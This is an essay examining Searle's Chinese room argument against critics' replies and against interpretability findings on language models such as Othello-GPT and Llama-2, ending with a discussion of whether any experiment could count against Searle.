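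Part of this diagnosis doesn't fit Othello-GPT. Schank's team wrote information about restaurants into their programs, so any connection with restaurants could have come from the team. Nobody wrote a representation of the board into Othello-GPT, so if the meaning of its internal states comes from people's minds, it must come from the researchers who trained the probes and chose the labels.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that interpreters would have much choice of reading. McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, argued that Searle had unknowingly made a claim about codes, and that the claim was false. If someone wants to read a Chinese conversation as stock-market predictions and decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, it must mean IBM every time it appears, and the other characters in those sentences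 must fit. The reading soon stops making sense. In English, a cipher that replaces each letter with another usually has only one solution if the message is longer than about 20 letters. Adding special rules could rescue the stock-market reading, but the rules would become about as long as the conversation itself.

In the same draft, McCarthy imagined a scientist who examines the memory of a program that speaks Chinese and matches the structures in it to words, statements about the world and conversational goals. He thought a substantially different match that also explained the program's behaviour was about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. Much of what researchers do with probes, decades later, is this kind of matching.

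Results on Othello-GPT partly support Searle. Researchers first used the labels "black" and "white", and linear probes did badly until Nanda's team switched to "mine" and "theirs". Sutter and colleagues later proved that an unrestricted map can match almost anything, but such a map stores the answers, much like McCarthy's special rules.

But McCarthy's argument rules out only interpretations with the wrong structure. Every legal game of Othello is still legal if the board is rotated by 180 degrees, so no one can tell from a list of moves which way round the board is. The marks could equally stand for 64 lamps wired to follow the same rules. Researchers do not choose the structure they find, but they may still be the ones who decide that it stands for a board and not for lamps. On theories that base meaning on a model's history, researchers do not decide this, because the moves in the training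 data came from Othello.

### What the man's ignorance proves

In the ledger example, the only evidence that nothing in the room understands Othello is that the man doesn't. Many critics think this is no evidence at all. One version of their argument, the virtual mind reply, holds that running a program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole defends this reply by imagining that people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle. A program could also answer in Chinese and Korean as if it were two people, each with different memories and each denying any knowledge of the other's language. If there were any understanding, it would not belong to the man, so asking him cannot settle whether there is any.

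The LessWrong post *Verbal parity* adds a condition to the systems reply. It accepts that the man understands nothing, but argues that the room as a whole would understand Chinese if it produced its answers with an internal model of how things in the world relate to one another. The parts of the model would have to be related in the same way as the parts of the world, and the system's inputs and outputs would need suitable causal links to what it models. The post tentatively credits this idea to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to track the positions of chess pieces from lists of moves.

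If the man memorised a model like this, the post's author would say that he had become two people, one of whom has no access to what the other means. This sounds extravagant, but it is plausible that part of a person can do something the person cannot. Jack Copeland notes that when people catch a cricket ball, modules in their brains solve tensor equations, though most of them could not solve one on paper. Searle's step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing inside him does" is therefore invalid as it stands.

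Searle responds that his critics beg the question, since their only reason for positing a second mind is that the system gives the right answers. This was a fair objection in 1980, when nobody could look for other evidence. A defender of the virtual mind can now also point to an internal model that the system uses. But Searle would say that this model, like the ledger, is only more syntax, and that nobody has yet explained how it could supply meaning.

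### The luminous room

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They denied that he could know the third premise, and they illustrated this with an argument about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

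Churchland and Churchland imagine a critic making this argument in the 1860s, just after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light is an electromagnetic wave. To support the third premise, the critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. Maxwell was right about the waves, but the critic would have to move the magnet about 10¹⁵ times faster for anyone to see them. Churchland and Churchland conclude that Searle's room may also look "semantically dark" only because we know so little about meaning. They add that his third premise is nearly the same claim as his conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to grant the premise.

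Searle answered that the two cases differ because physicists can explain light by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, while symbols have no physical properties of their own. He granted the analogy if the Churchlands meant the physics of the machine that handles the symbols, but he considered it irrelevant to strong AI, which holds that only the program matters. In response to the charge of begging the question, he said he had not argued for the third premise at length because he took it to be a logical truth.

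That answer seems to conflate two claims. The first is that form alone contains no meaning, which is trivially true if we define a formal symbol as one considered apart from any meaning. The argument needs a stronger claim, that no physical system could come to have thoughts about things by running a program, and this does not follow from the definition. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because a cook can make something crumbly by following a recipe, even though the recipe itself is not crumbly.

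Searle can reply to this parody too: a recipe lists ingredients such as flour and butter, and following its steps with sand would not make a cake, but a program lists no ingredients. The parody shows that a program on paper differs from a running program. It doesn't show whether understanding depends on what a system is made of, as crumbliness does, or whether any working mechanism can produce it, as with keeping time.

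### Has the room gone out of date?

Two recent critics argue that Searle's room no longer resembles the systems people apply it to. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the journalist Robert Wright argues that the room contains only rules for turning one string of symbols into another, while a language model has an intermediate step in which it maps words onto meaning. He illustrates this with a graph that plots animals by deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model's map is similar but has thousands of dimensions. Wright expects Searle to object that this relates words only to other words, and replies that newer models also process images. For example, a model can identify an apple through a phone's camera and suggest desserts.

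Searle had already put a camera on his robot and argued that it sends the man only more symbols, so the camera does not answer him. The better answer is that it may not matter whether the man knows about the camera. Many philosophers hold that internal states get their content from causal links to the world or from a history of selection, whether or not anyone in the system knows about them. Neither of these is syntax, so one could accept Searle's third premise as written and still hold that a trained model's states are about apples.

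Wright also observes that Searle later described his argument as one about consciousness. The argument in the 1980 paper does not depend on consciousness. The paper mentions consciousness once in passing, though Wright says it never does. Wright prefers to define understanding by the kind of information processing that occurs when people understand something. This definition makes the question easier to study, but it assumes the functionalism that Searle rejects.

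Kim makes a more careful case in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, a paper on the PhilSci-Archive. Kim argues that the room persuades people because it evokes a picture of AI in which a designer has written fixed rules, the symbols have no systematic relations to one another, and the man has no idea what kind of thing he is processing. Kim cites Othello-GPT and the map in Llama-2 as evidence against the first part of this picture. Kim's evidence against the last part is an experiment in which researchers injected a concept into a model's activations and asked the model about it. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time.

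Kim does not claim to refute Searle or to show that these models understand. The paper proposes that we replace the yes-or-no question with a profile,

U = (S, M, P)

where S is how well a system's internal states capture the structure of the world, M is its access to those states, and P is felt experience. Kim gives the Chinese room a high P, because there is a conscious man in it, and values near zero for S and M. Language models have a substantial S, a limited M and an unknown P.

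The profile helps keep these things apart, but the low S belongs to one kind of rule book, not to rooms in general. If the man worked from the weights of Llama-2, the room would contain Llama-2's map and score as highly as the model does. Searle's premises require only that someone could follow the rules without understanding, not that a person wrote them. Kim grants that the formal argument may survive, so the paper's target is the intuition that a rule book contains no meaning. I think the paper succeeds against that intuition, because it is easier to feel sure of it when one imagines the rule book as a list of matching shapes.

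### What brains are supposed to have

Neurons release chemicals in response to other chemicals, and no individual neuron understands what a hamburger is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ray Kurzweil's argument that Searle's reasoning would also show that people understand nothing, because the brain works by changing concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves.

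Searle can answer that we already know brains produce minds, and that his argument never relied on the parts being simple. In his view, often called *biological naturalism*, understanding is a biological phenomenon like digestion, and specific brain processes cause specific mental states. Some kinds of thirst, for example, are caused by neurons firing in the hypothalamus in response to the peptide angiotensin II. A program can simulate this activity in any material, but Searle holds that the simulation does not produce thirst, just as a simulated stomach does not digest pizza.

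Searle accepted that things other than living brains could think, though people sometimes describe his view as denying this. He wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that Martians might have minds even though their brains were made of different stuff. In the 1990 article he allowed that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and called the question of artificial thinkers "up for grabs". He required only that such a machine have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's, much as an electric engine needs a certain power output to drive a car as fast as a petrol one.

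Searle's argument also proves less than he sometimes claimed. If running a program is not enough for understanding, a computer that runs one might still understand because of something else about it. To conclude that the computer understands nothing, Searle also has to assume that it lacks the relevant causal powers. He thought it scientifically out of the question that computers give off consciousness as they give off heat, but he said explicitly that the Chinese room does not refute this idea.

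The assumption is hard to check because Searle never identified the powers. Churchland and Churchland point out that brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot, which presumably does not matter, and that only research can show which powers do. They cite the engineer Carver Mead, whose team built an artificial retina and cochlea from silicon. The chips responded to real light and sound much as the natural organs do, without any of the brain's chemicals. Kim similarly complains that "causal powers" names a type of material without identifying which of its properties matter.

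Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the difficulty by imagining surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before. If Searle is right about programs, she would presumably at some point stop meaning anything by her words, though neither she nor anyone else would report a change. Searle can accept this consequence, but he has no account of when it would happen.

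### Could an experiment count against Searle?

No probe or edit could refute the third premise as Searle understands it. A network's activations are the same numbers, apart from rounding, whether a chip computes them or a man works them out with a pencil. A probe reads those numbers and an edit changes them, so neither can detect anything that depends on what the system is made of. Søgaard proposes counting a model as having inferential meaning if and only if it has formed a world model. Searle would reject this test because a large enough ledger of pencil calculations could pass it.

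This does not make his view inconsistent or evasive, because he never predicted that computers would lack internal structure. He already grants that the room produces perfect Chinese, so even a language model with a complete and reliable model of the world would be consistent with his view. It would, however, refute critics who predicted that language models could not form such a model.

For the same reason, the models' failures, such as TaxiGPT losing its position or a model defining a rhyme scheme and then failing to use it, are not evidence for Searle's view. He would deny understanding even to a model that made no mistakes. His view also cannot help anyone decide which of two systems to trust, since it implies that neither understands.

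The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem for Searle's view. If a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand, real understanding would be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle answered a similar objection by saying he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, and each of us knows the difference between hearing a language we understand and hearing one we don't. But we can also detect that difference in other people by talking to them.

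Research on brains could test Searle's view better than research on language models. Suppose neuroscientists replaced parts of the brain that people use to understand speech with other materials, and found that understanding survived every change as long as the pattern of activity stayed the same. Searle could still say that the patients only seemed to understand, even to themselves. But his comparison of understanding to digestion and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, would look mistaken.
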